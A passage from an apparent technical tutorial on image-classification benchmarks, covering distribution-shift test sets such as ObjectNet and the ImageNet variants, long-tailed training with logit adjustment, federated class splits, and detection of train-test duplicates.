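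On those 113 classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own images. Assigning rooms at random weakens the link between object and room, which remains in photos collected from the web. Random assignment does not isolate the cause of the drop, however, because the homes, cameras and choice of objects also changed. Each photo is labelled with its assigned room, viewpoint and rotation, so comparing accuracy across these labels within ObjectNet tests each factor more cleanly than the overall drop does.

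Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objects that many ObjectNet photos contain several things, while ImageNet photos often show one object close up. If a photo labelled "teapot" shows a teapot on a table, a network that answers "table" is marked wrong. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photos of the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, then tested networks on the cropped pictures. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photos, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on whole photos. His whole-photo scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average over altered copies of each image. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

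The comparison within Borji's own code gives the better estimate of cropping's effect, since only the crop changes. But it doesn't show that clutter explains 20 to 30 points of the drop, because ImageNet photos have backgrounds too, and cropping may also raise accuracy on them, as it did for Beery and colleagues at both old and new cameras. A fair test would crop both sets. Borji concludes that a large gap would remain even if cropping added 25 points to the best published score.

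ObjectNet has other biases that cropping can't remove. Every object is small enough to move and safe to handle. Barbu and colleagues told checkers to be permissive so that the dataset wouldn't favour images that people find easy. Both papers report that some photos are hard for humans. Part of the remaining gap could therefore come from photos that people also find hard, and measuring that part would require a human score on the same photos.

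### ImageNet-A keeps one network's mistakes

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photos that networks misclassify. For 200 ImageNet classes, they downloaded labelled photos from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and a search engine. They ran two versions of the ResNet-50 network on ten crops of each photo. They discarded a photo if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear, then picked clear photos by hand. For dragonflies, the network filter cut 81,413 photos to 8,925, the limit on repeats cut those to 1,452, and selection by hand left 80.

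ImageNet-A consists of the 7,500 photos left after filtering. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on them. Ordinary networks usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photos of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%.

The filter makes the score depend on how similar a network's mistakes are to ResNet-50's. Take three networks that are equally accurate on the unfiltered photos, and suppose we keep only the photos that the first one gets wrong:

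| Network | All photos | Photos the filter network gets right | Photos it gets wrong (the benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter network | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| One with similar mistakes | 80% | 97.5% | 10% |
| One with different mistakes | 80% | 87.5% | 50% |

The third network leads the second by 40 points on the benchmark but is no better overall. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ten times more training data added less than 10 points, while changes of architecture were more promising. But some of the gain from a new architecture may arise simply because it differs from ResNet-50, so an improvement on ImageNet-A needs to be confirmed on photos that were not filtered using any network.

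DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy shows that ResNet-50 is not the only model that makes these mistakes. We can't use it to estimate how common the mistakes are, because the 80 dragonfly photos were picked by hand from a set about a thousand times larger.

### Drawings, sketches and corrupted photos

The instructions to ImageNet's annotators excluded drawings and paintings, so networks trained on ImageNet have seen few of either. Two test sets consist almost entirely of such images. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) describes the images in ImageNet-R, which covers 200 ImageNet classes, as stylised versions of those classes. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes. Sketches lack colour and most texture, so they test whether a network can use shape. But artists also tend to leave out clutter and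 choose a typical pose, which makes the object easier to find, so the score measures the net effect of these differences.

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, modifies the ImageNet validation photos themselves. It applies 15 types of corruption, which *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) groups into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five levels of severity. Let $E_{s,c}(f)$ be the error of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares it with that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

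$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's error on each of the 15 corruption types divided by AlexNet's error on the same type, then averaged over the types. It is given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

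A network can get a low mCE just by having high accuracy on clean photos. AlexNet's error on clean photos is 43.5%. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's average error to 80% and a newer network's from 24% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, even though both networks' error rose by about 36 points. The relative version of the score subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, which gives 36/36.5, or 99%.

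Because ImageNet-C reuses the same photos and labels, neither a new selection of images nor new labelling mistakes can explain a drop in accuracy. But its corruptions are synthetic and known in advance, so a developer can train on similar ones. Borji cites a study of 204 ImageNet networks in which robustness to synthetic changes only weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. Web-scale training sets also contain many blurred and compressed pictures, which motivated a newer set of corruptions called LAION-C.

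### Wrong labels and overlapping classes

Even a perfect classifier can't reach 100% if some recorded labels are wrong or some photos fit two classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "bee" and "honeycomb", and for "sink" and "medicine cabinet", and one photo may well show both. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong labels and $m$ the share of photos that fit two classes equally well, with one of them recorded at random. The highest expected score is then

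$$1 - \varepsilon - \frac{m}{2}$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong and another 20% of the photos have two valid labels, a network that recognises every object but guesses between valid labels will score about 85%. On the standard test set, a network may exceed this figure by learning which of the two labels ImageNet's annotators tended to record. If the annotators of a new test set tend to choose differently, the network's accuracy falls even though it recognises the objects as well as before.

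Keeping only the images that a network misclassifies makes wrong labels more common, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the label is wrong. If 2% of the 81,413 dragonfly photos had been mislabelled and nearly all had survived the filter, they would have made up 18% of the remaining 8,925. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore relied on graduate students who had memorised the class list, and avoided classes that tend to overlap.

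Anyone using such a test set can estimate its ceiling by re-annotating a random sample:

1. Draw the sample from all test images. Checking only a network's apparent mistakes misses the wrong labels that it agrees with.
2. Mix in images from the standard test set, without telling the annotators which are which, to get a ceiling for both.
3. For each image, offer the recorded label along with the top guesses of several dissimilar networks, and let annotators accept more than one.
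4. Use new annotators. Reusing the judgements that selected the images repeats the bias in ImageNetV2.
5. Include control images with known answers. Engstrom and colleagues put six images of other classes in each grid of 48 and dropped workers who often failed their checks.

If 32 labels in a sample of 400 are wrong, the error rate is 8%, with a 95% margin of about 2.7 points. The accepted labels can also be used to rescore networks by multi-label accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label. This is better than the older top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the recorded label is among the network's five best guesses. As Borji notes, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a network that lists all five for any turtle is always scored as correct.

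### Scores from 2026

The drops above are for networks from 2012 to 2019. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from CLIP ViT-B/16, a 2021 model that learned from captioned web images and classifies a photo by comparing it with the class names. Huang and colleagues tested it unchanged and with 23 methods that use unlabelled test images to adjust its predictions.

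| Test set | CLIP unchanged | Lowest of 23 methods | Highest of 23 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 65.9% | 71.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9% | 46.8% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet-C (average accuracy) | 25.5% | 3.9% | 30.9% |

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each have only 200 classes, and evaluators normally restrict the model's predictions to those classes. CLIP's higher score on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet is therefore not evidence that it classifies drawings more accurately than photos. The right comparison for each set is accuracy on ordinary photos of the same 200 classes. Huang and colleagues average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch and subtract the result from accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the 9.5-point drop they report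 for unchanged CLIP is hard to interpret.

These methods' scores span 4 points on ImageNetV2, 5 on ImageNet and almost 12 on ImageNet-A, so ImageNetV2 separates the methods no better than ImageNet does. Which methods help also depends on the test set. BCA, which updates its description of each class as test images arrive, gains 8 points on ImageNet-A but loses 10 on ImageNet-Sketch and falls to 3.9% on ImageNet-C. For adapted versions of this one model, every set except ImageNetV2 therefore still shows differences that the standard test does not. However, CLIP ViT-B/16 was five years old by then, and stronger models may be much closer together, especially on ImageNet-R, where the best method already reaches 79%.

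## Making some classes rare

Long-tailed benchmarks change how often each class appears but keep the same kind of photo, unlike ImageNetV2, which replaces the test photos and keeps the 1,000 classes equally common. The designer makes some classes rare in the training set and leaves the test set balanced, which produces a label shift of known size. "Long-tailed" refers to a bar chart of the class sizes, which has a few tall bars followed by a long tail of short ones.

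### Cutting a long tail from CIFAR

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, cut it down with an exponential rule. Number the $K$ classes from 0 and let $n_0$ be the size of the largest. Class $k$ then keeps

$$n_k = n_0\,\rho^{-k/(K-1)}$$

images, where the imbalance ratio $\rho$ is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. With $\rho = 100$, each class is about 0.6 times as large as the one before it:

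| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000 | 2,997 | 1,796 | 1,077 | 645 | 387 | 232 | 139 | 83 | 50 |

These add up to 12,406 images, the total that *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) gives for this dataset, CIFAR-10-LT. The test set still has 1,000 images of every class.

Suppose a model is right on every image of the seven largest classes and wrong on every image of the three smallest. Those three make up 272 of the 12,406 training images, or 2.2%. The model would score 97.8% on test images with the same class frequencies as the training set, but 70% on the balanced test.

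Raising the ratio also shrinks the training set. The full CIFAR-100 training set has 50,000 images, but *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) lists 19,572 for CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 10 and 10,847 at a ratio of 100. If accuracy falls as the ratio rises, some of the fall may come from having fewer images overall. Training a network on about 108 images of each class, which matches the total at a ratio of 100, would show how much.

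The order of the classes matters too. The usual code follows CIFAR-10's own order, so aeroplanes are always the most common class and trucks the rarest. Trucks are easy to mistake for cars, the second most common class, so a different order might give a noticeably different score. Averaging over several random orders would remove the dependence on any single order.

### Larger datasets with long tails

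Three larger datasets appear in most papers on the subject. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, give their sizes:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,800 | 1,280 | 5 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 | 5 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,500 | 1,000 | 2 |

The first two are artificial. Their makers cut them from ImageNet and the Places scene collection, choosing the class sizes from a Pareto distribution with a power of 6, according to *No One Left Behind* (2023). iNaturalist 2018 consists of photos of plants, animals and other organisms, and its imbalance is natural because some species have far more photos than others.

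Researchers usually report accuracy over all classes and then for three sets of classes. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) defines these sets by the number of training images per class. Many-shot classes have more than 100, medium-shot classes have 20 to 100, and few-shot classes have fewer than 20. Here whole classes are rare, whereas the rare groups in Waterbirds combined a common class with a rare background.

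If a designer removes training images of a class at random, the remaining ones come from the same distribution as the class's test images. Only $P(y)$ has changed, so the benchmark isolates label shift. But a naturally rare species may live in one remote valley or have been photographed by only two people, in which case its few training photos are also a narrow sample of what it looks like.

Naturally rare classes, however, are not always the hardest. One of Kang and colleagues' methods reached about 69% accuracy on each of iNaturalist's many-, medium- and few-shot groups of species. On ImageNet-LT, their methods were much less accurate on the few-shot classes than on the others.

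The iNaturalist scores are also coarser. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) describes a test set with only three images per species, compared with 50 per class for ImageNet-LT. Accuracy on a single species can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so only averages over many species are informative. The same three images also serve as the validation set, so researchers who use them to choose training settings will report scores that are slightly too high.

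### Why weighting the loss is not enough

An obvious remedy is to multiply the loss on each image by one over the size of its class. On CIFAR-10-LT, a truck would then count 100 times as much as an aeroplane. Cui and colleagues note that these weights work poorly on large datasets with strong imbalance. They argue that each additional image of a class is worth less than the one before, since it increasingly resembles images already in the set. If a class has $N$ distinct prototypes, they estimate the effective number among $n$ images as

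$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, the 5,000 aeroplanes count as 993 images and the 50 trucks as 49. Weighting by $1/E_n$ makes each truck count 20 times as much as an aeroplane. In practice nobody knows $N$, so Cui and colleagues use one value for all classes in a dataset.

Any such weighting has little effect once a network fits all its training images, as with group DRO on Waterbirds. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes changing the network's scores instead.

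### Deriving logit adjustment

On a balanced test, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy. For a classifier $f$ it equals

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} P(x \mid y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the classifier answers $y$ for image $x$ and 0 otherwise. The classifier gives one answer per image, so each image contributes $P(x \mid y)$ for a single class. The sum is largest if that is always the class with the largest $P(x \mid y)$. By Bayes' rule,

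$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(y)}$$

and $P(x)$ is the same for every class. The best answer is therefore the class with the largest $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$.

A network trained by ERM with the cross-entropy loss gives each class a score $s_y(x)$, also called a logit, and estimates $P(y \mid x)$ as proportional to $e^{s_y(x)}$. Write $\pi_y$ for the share of training images in class $y$. Taking logarithms gives the rule

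$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \left( s_y(x) - \log \pi_y \right)$$

Suppose a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT gives a photo a 90% probability of showing an aeroplane and a 5% probability of showing a truck.

| | Aeroplane | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 90% | 5% |
| Share of training images | 40.3% | 0.403% |
| Probability divided by share | 2.2 | 12.4 |
| The same in logarithms | −0.11 + 0.91 = 0.80 | −3.00 + 5.51 = 2.52 |

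The answer changes from aeroplane to truck. None of the remaining classes can overtake truck, because together they have only 5% of the probability and each is more common than truck in training. If the network's probabilities are accurate, "truck" would be right for only 5% of such photos at the training frequencies, but on the balanced test a truck is 5.6 times as likely as an aeroplane.

Logit adjustment thus raises balanced accuracy but lowers plain accuracy on test data with the training class frequencies. If the test frequencies are known but unequal, the same derivation leads to subtracting the log of each class's training frequency from its logit and adding the log of its test frequency.

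### How much it helps

Menon and colleagues tested the rule in two forms. One subtracts $\tau \log \pi_y$ from the scores after training, where $\tau$ compensates for overconfident or underconfident networks. The other adds $\log \pi_y$ to the scores inside the training loss but not when predicting. The table gives the error on balanced tests.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
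|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| Adjusted after training, $\tau = 1$ | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Adjusted after training, best $\tau$ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted in the loss | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

With $\tau = 1$, the rule needs no extra training or tuning and lowers error by 3 to 5 points on every dataset. The "best $\tau$" row is less trustworthy. Menon and colleagues describe its $\tau$ as the best possible value, and if they chose it by test error, the 19.1% is too optimistic.

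A network's learned class biases may not match the training frequencies. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces $\pi_y$ with the average probability that the network gives to class $y$ over a balanced set of images. This change improved a range of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist 2018.

Training can also over-correct for class imbalance. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment on CIFAR-100-LT with class-balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often during training. Few-shot accuracy rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but many-shot accuracy fell from 62.4% to 48.7% and overall accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0%. This is expected from the derivation, because balanced sampling already makes $P(y)$ equal for all classes, so adjusting again for the original frequencies corrects the same imbalance twice.

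### Keeping the features and rebalancing the classifier

A network can do badly on rare classes because its features are poor or because its last layer favours common classes. To separate these causes, Kang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way, then froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer with class-balanced sampling. Both stages used the same long-tailed training set, whereas deep feature reweighting needs a separate balanced one.

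| Training | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, ordinary sampling | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| One stage, class-balanced sampling | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Two stages, retraining the whole network | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Two stages, retraining only the last layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Retraining only the last layer gave the best overall result, so the features learned in ordinary training were good enough for much better decisions on rare classes. Retraining the whole network with balanced sampling gave a lower score in all three sets of classes.

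Medium-shot classes account for more of the overall gain than few-shot classes, although the few-shot column shows the largest change. ImageNet-LT has 385 many-shot, 479 medium-shot and 136 few-shot classes. When each group's change is weighted by its number of classes, the 5.1-point overall gain consists of 4.2 points from medium-shot classes and 2.6 from few-shot classes, less 1.7 lost on many-shot classes.

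Kang and colleagues also tried rescaling the last layer's weights, which needs no second stage. In their ordinary networks, these weights were larger for common classes, so they divided each class's weight vector by a power of its length. This scored 49.4%, almost the same as retraining. Menon and colleagues found that whether rescaling helps depends on the training algorithm. When they trained with Adam, a popular alternative to the momentum method, the weights were not larger for common classes, and rescaling them did not help.

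Kang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that, given an imbalanced training set, ordinary sampling produces better features than the balanced alternatives they tried. The experiments don't establish their broader suggestion that data imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning good features, because they did not compare these features with those from a balanced training set of the same size. Even after rebalancing, few-shot classes scored 34.5 points below many-shot ones. A new last layer can correct a preference for common classes, but it can't make up for the lack of variety in five photos of a class.

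### Fine-tuned foundation models

Since about 2021, researchers have increasingly started from foundation models, which are networks trained on very broad data for others to adapt. They usually choose CLIP. Shi and colleagues freeze its image network, add small trainable modules with less than 1% as many parameters, and train these with the logit-adjusted loss. They initialise the last layer with CLIP's representation of each class name, which gives even a class with five photos a sensible starting point.

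The table compares this method, LIFT+, with the best earlier result without a foundation model that Shi and colleagues list. The last row shows CLIP's result before any training on the dataset, as measured by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*.

| Accuracy | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, best earlier network | 60.9% | 41.2% | 76.1% |
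| All classes, LIFT+ | 77.0% | 51.5% | 79.2% |
| Few-shot classes, best earlier network | 41.0% | 35.3% | 74.8% |
| Few-shot classes, LIFT+ | 71.7% | 51.6% | 80.8% |
| Few-shot classes, CLIP without training | 66.0% | 45.5% | 4.1% |

Chen and Su (2026), in *SciLT*, calculate relative gains of 26%, 25% and 4% for an earlier version of LIFT+, and attribute the 4% gain, on iNaturalist, to the dataset's fine distinctions between thousands of species. The contrast is partly due to the measure, since a score of 76.1% leaves less room to improve. LIFT+ removes 41% of the errors on ImageNet-LT, 18% on Places-LT and 13% on iNaturalist, so iNaturalist is not far behind Places-LT when gains are measured this way.

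Training more of a foundation model's parameters can lower accuracy. Shi and colleagues got 71.6% on ImageNet-LT when they adjusted all of CLIP's parameters, compared with 73.6% when they trained only a new last layer. The drop was in the rare classes, even though they used logit adjustment. They found that the network's features for training photos of rare classes no longer resembled its features for test photos of the same classes. Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025), in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, likewise argue that a network learns only part of a rare class. Logit adjustment assumes that $P(x \mid y)$ is the same in training and testing. This can hold for the photos but fail for the network's features, for example if the network has memorised five training photos of a class.

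### Has pretraining already supplied the rare classes?

Without training on any images from ImageNet-LT, CLIP scores 67.9% on its many-shot classes and 66.0% on its few-shot classes. Both figures are higher than the 60.9% of the best earlier network. Classes with five photos in ImageNet-LT are evidently not rare in CLIP's pre-training data, so a high few-shot score for a model built on CLIP is poor evidence that it can learn a class from five photos.

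Shi and colleagues report no ImageNet-LT results for another foundation model, trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, because the two datasets share classes. The same objection applies to CLIP, although its overlap is harder to measure because its training images are not public.

CLIP scores only 4.1% on iNaturalist, so it can't match photos to most species names. It may still have seen these species in training, since web captions may call a bird by its common name or just "bird". The foundation model trained on ImageNet-21K, which covers many plants and animals, raised LIFT+ from 79.2% to 81.1%. This suggests that relevant pretraining still helps when the names are unfamiliar.

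Pretraining data are also long-tailed. Chen and colleagues estimated which classes were rare in CLIP's training data by finding the adjustment to CLIP's scores that worked best on balanced images. After fine-tuning on Places-LT, accuracy was lowest for classes that were rare in both the pretraining data and Places-LT. Logit adjustment largely corrected the imbalance in Places-LT but not the imbalance in the pretraining data. How rare a class is for a pretrained model therefore depends on the pretraining data as well as the benchmark's training set.

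Medical images provide a test with less help from pretraining. Chen and Su compared CLIP, fine-tuned with small modules, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. These are the results on chest X-rays, where the test set keeps the natural class frequencies:

| Network and loss | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary loss | 41.0% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-18, logit-adjusted loss | 22.2% | 24.6% |
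| Fine-tuned CLIP, ordinary loss | 39.7% | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, logit-adjusted loss | 19.7% | 20.8% |

CLIP did worse than the small network with either loss and on either score. In the table, logit adjustment raised balanced accuracy but nearly halved plain accuracy. CLIP's worse performance does not extend to all medical images. With logit adjustment, fine-tuned CLIP's balanced accuracy on skin lesions was 72.4%, against 65.9% for ResNet-18. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not be the only cause of either difference.

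A designer who wants to test learning from few examples can run the pretrained model on each class before training it further. Classes it already recognises well are unsuitable as rare classes.

### A different class mix for each participant

In federated learning, a class can be common overall but rare for a particular participant. In the basic method, federated averaging, each participant trains a copy of the network for a while on its own images. A server then averages the parameters of all the copies and sends the result back for another round.

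Researchers usually simulate the differences between participants by dividing up a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10. For each participant they draw the class shares $q_1, \dots, q_K$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1:

$$p(q_1,\dots,q_K) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} q_k^{\alpha-1}$$

The concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how even the shares are. A simple summary is the chance that two images drawn at random from a participant's distribution belong to the same class, which is $(1+\alpha)/(1+K\alpha)$ on average. For ten classes and 500 images per participant:

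| $\alpha$ | Chance of the same class | What a participant might hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1% | Roughly 35 to 65 images of every class |
| 1 | 18.2% | About 145 images of the largest class and 5 of the smallest |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 330, 110, 40, 15 and 5 images of five classes, none of the other five |

With $\alpha = 100$, each participant's data is almost a random sample of the whole dataset, in which an image has a 10% chance of belonging to any given class. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each participant has its own long tail of rare classes, and a class that is rare for one may be the largest for another.

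$\alpha$ alone does not specify the split. Some papers divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so their $\alpha = 1$ with ten classes corresponds to 0.1 in the table. Others draw shares for each class and use them to divide its images among the participants, who then also differ in how many images they hold. Results also depend on the test set, because a network that favours a participant's common classes will do well on images with that participant's mix and badly on a balanced test.

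In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) used Dirichlet draws to divide CIFAR-10 among participants and found that accuracy under federated averaging fell as the participants' class mixes diverged. In the most skewed settings, it was as low as 30.1%. Adding momentum at the server, which carries part of the previous updates into each new one, raised this to 76.9%. The images and their division among the participants were the same, so most of the shortfall came from how the server combined the participants' models. A federated benchmark score therefore depends on the averaging method as well as on $\alpha$, and comparing scores at two values of $\alpha$ is informative only if the averaging method is well tuned for both.

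## Finding and removing dependence between images

Many image collections contain images that are not independent of each other. A camera trap takes ten frames of one passing deer, a single brain scan yields dozens of slices, two adjacent satellite tiles can show halves of the same field, and a web search returns one photo in several sizes. This dependence is a different problem from class imbalance, since the images in a long-tailed training set can still be independent draws.

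Dependence between images, as in the earlier example of bursts of frames, causes two problems. When related images are split between the training and test sets, they leak answers and raise the score. The usual error bar is also too narrow if the test set contains images related to each other. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. Keeping each burst on one side of the split prevents the leak, but the test set still consists of bursts, so the usual error bar is still too narrow.

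### The search for near-duplicates

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test and 50,000 training images, which makes 500 million pairs to compare. Nobody can check them all by eye, so the usual search narrows them down first:

1. Run every image through a neural network and keep its features, also called its embedding. These numbers should change little when someone crops or recolours the picture.
2. For each test image, find the training image with the closest embedding.
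3. Sort these pairs by distance and inspect them by hand, closest first.
4. Remove the duplicates or replace them with new images.

Barz and Denzler (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Do we train on test data?*. One annotator went through the pairs and stopped after 20 consecutive pairs of different pictures. Most of the duplicates were the same photograph shifted, stretched or recoloured, so a search for identical pixels would have missed them. Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, the web collection both datasets came from.

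| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total, as a share of the test set | 3.3% | 10% |
| ResNet-110 error on images with a training duplicate | 0% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-110 error on the original test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-110 error on the cleaned test set | 5.8% | 29.2% |
| Average rise in error over six networks | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

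The table shows that 2.9% and 8.9% of test images also appear in training, slightly less than the 3.3% and 10% that other papers often quote for this share. The share also depends on what counts as a duplicate, since Recht and colleagues put it at 8% for CIFAR-10.

Leaked answers probably account for only part of the rise in error. Dropping the 891 leaked images from CIFAR-100 would raise ResNet-110's error from 26.1% to 28.3%. Replacing them raised it to 29.2%, so the network must have misclassified about 38% of the replacements. On CIFAR-10, dropping the leaked images would give an error of 5.4%, and the network must have misclassified about 17% of the replacements. These new images were evidently harder than the ones that were kept, much as in ImageNetV2, although Barz and Denzler tried to avoid this.

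The ranking of the six networks hardly changed. Two of them swapped places on CIFAR-10, where they had been 0.01 points apart. But all six were large enough to memorise the whole training set, so the comparison can't show whether duplicates put smaller networks at a disadvantage.

### Leakage can also lower a score

Larger collections have too many pairs to inspect by hand, so auditors set a similarity threshold. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, 2025) compared CLIP embeddings and counted two images as near-identical if their cosine similarity was above 0.95. They tested this threshold on altered copies of 5,000 photos. It almost never matched two different photos, but it found only 16% of the altered copies, some of which were rotated or had inverted colours. Their counts are therefore lower bounds. Even so, they found leakage in all five datasets whose training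 and test images they compared.

On ImageNet, they measured how a ResNet-50 trained on its training set did on the affected validation images:

| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 80.4% |
| Match in training with the same label | 812 | 96.1% |
| Match in training with a different label | 868 | 31.0% |
| No match found | The rest | 81.0% |

Leakage thus lowered the overall score slightly, because about half of the matched images had a different label in training. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network memorised the training labels. Overlapping classes could also explain some of the low accuracy, since a network that had never seen a photo that fits two classes equally well would be right only about half the time. However, the accuracy was 31%, well below half, which suggests that the training copy made the network more likely to predict the other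 label.

### Satellite tiles: 93% of the validation set

In the AIcrowd Mapping Challenge, networks outline buildings in satellite image tiles. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou found in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) that 56,368 of the challenge's 60,317 validation tiles (93%) were also in the training set.

One study found duplicate image tiles using a perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same when a picture's brightness or contrast changes. Computing the hash involves shrinking the picture, applying a cosine transform to describe its coarse pattern of light and dark, keeping the 64 lowest frequencies, and recording whether each is above the average. Two tiles with the same 64 bits count as duplicates. Rotating or flipping a tile changes its hash, so the researchers also hashed rotated and flipped versions. Removing all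 repeats and leaks left 15,392 of the 280,741 training tiles.

The published network HiSup had an average precision of 79.7 on test tiles that were also in the training set and 65.4 on the others. Its overall score of 79.4 is therefore almost no guide to its performance on new tiles. Adimoolam and colleagues also show that HiSup reproduces mistakes in the annotations, such as missing buildings. A network could hardly infer these mistakes from the image, so this is good evidence of memorisation, although the unseen tiles may also be harder. Even 65.4 may be too high for a new city, because a hash does not detect test tiles that lie next to training tiles.

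Hashes also produce false matches. In another aerial dataset, the few images that matched showed different patches of plain water or grass. A sample of matches therefore needs to be checked by hand.

### Is it the leak or the smaller training set?

Removing duplicates usually shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy even if nothing had leaked. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) separates the effect of a smaller training set from the effect of removing leakage, using images of malware. Some security researchers make such images by turning the bytes of a malicious program into grey pixels, then train an image classifier to name the program's family.

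Repeated files are typically removed from these benchmarks by comparing file hashes, which change if a single byte changes. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate therefore both pass this check, even though their code produces the same image. In MalNet-Tiny, 14.9% of the test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image after such a check. Photographs can have the same problem if someone saves one picture twice as a JPEG, so a duplicate search should compare the images the network receives.

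Larson and Leach linked near-duplicate images into groups, kept one image per group, and retrained a ResNet-50. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of seven benchmarks, and the drops on the other two were within the error range. On MalNet-Tiny, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 70.3%.

As a control, they trained on a random set of the same reduced size. But this set contains fewer distinct images than the deduplicated set and may include copies of test images, so the comparison changes two more things at once. Two other comparisons are more informative.

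To test whether the smaller training set explained the drop, they fixed the test set and removed every relative of a test image from the training pool. They then compared training on one image per group with training on the whole remaining pool, which had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images. The two accuracies differed by at most 1.3 points on any of the five benchmarks, so the smaller training set does not explain the drop.

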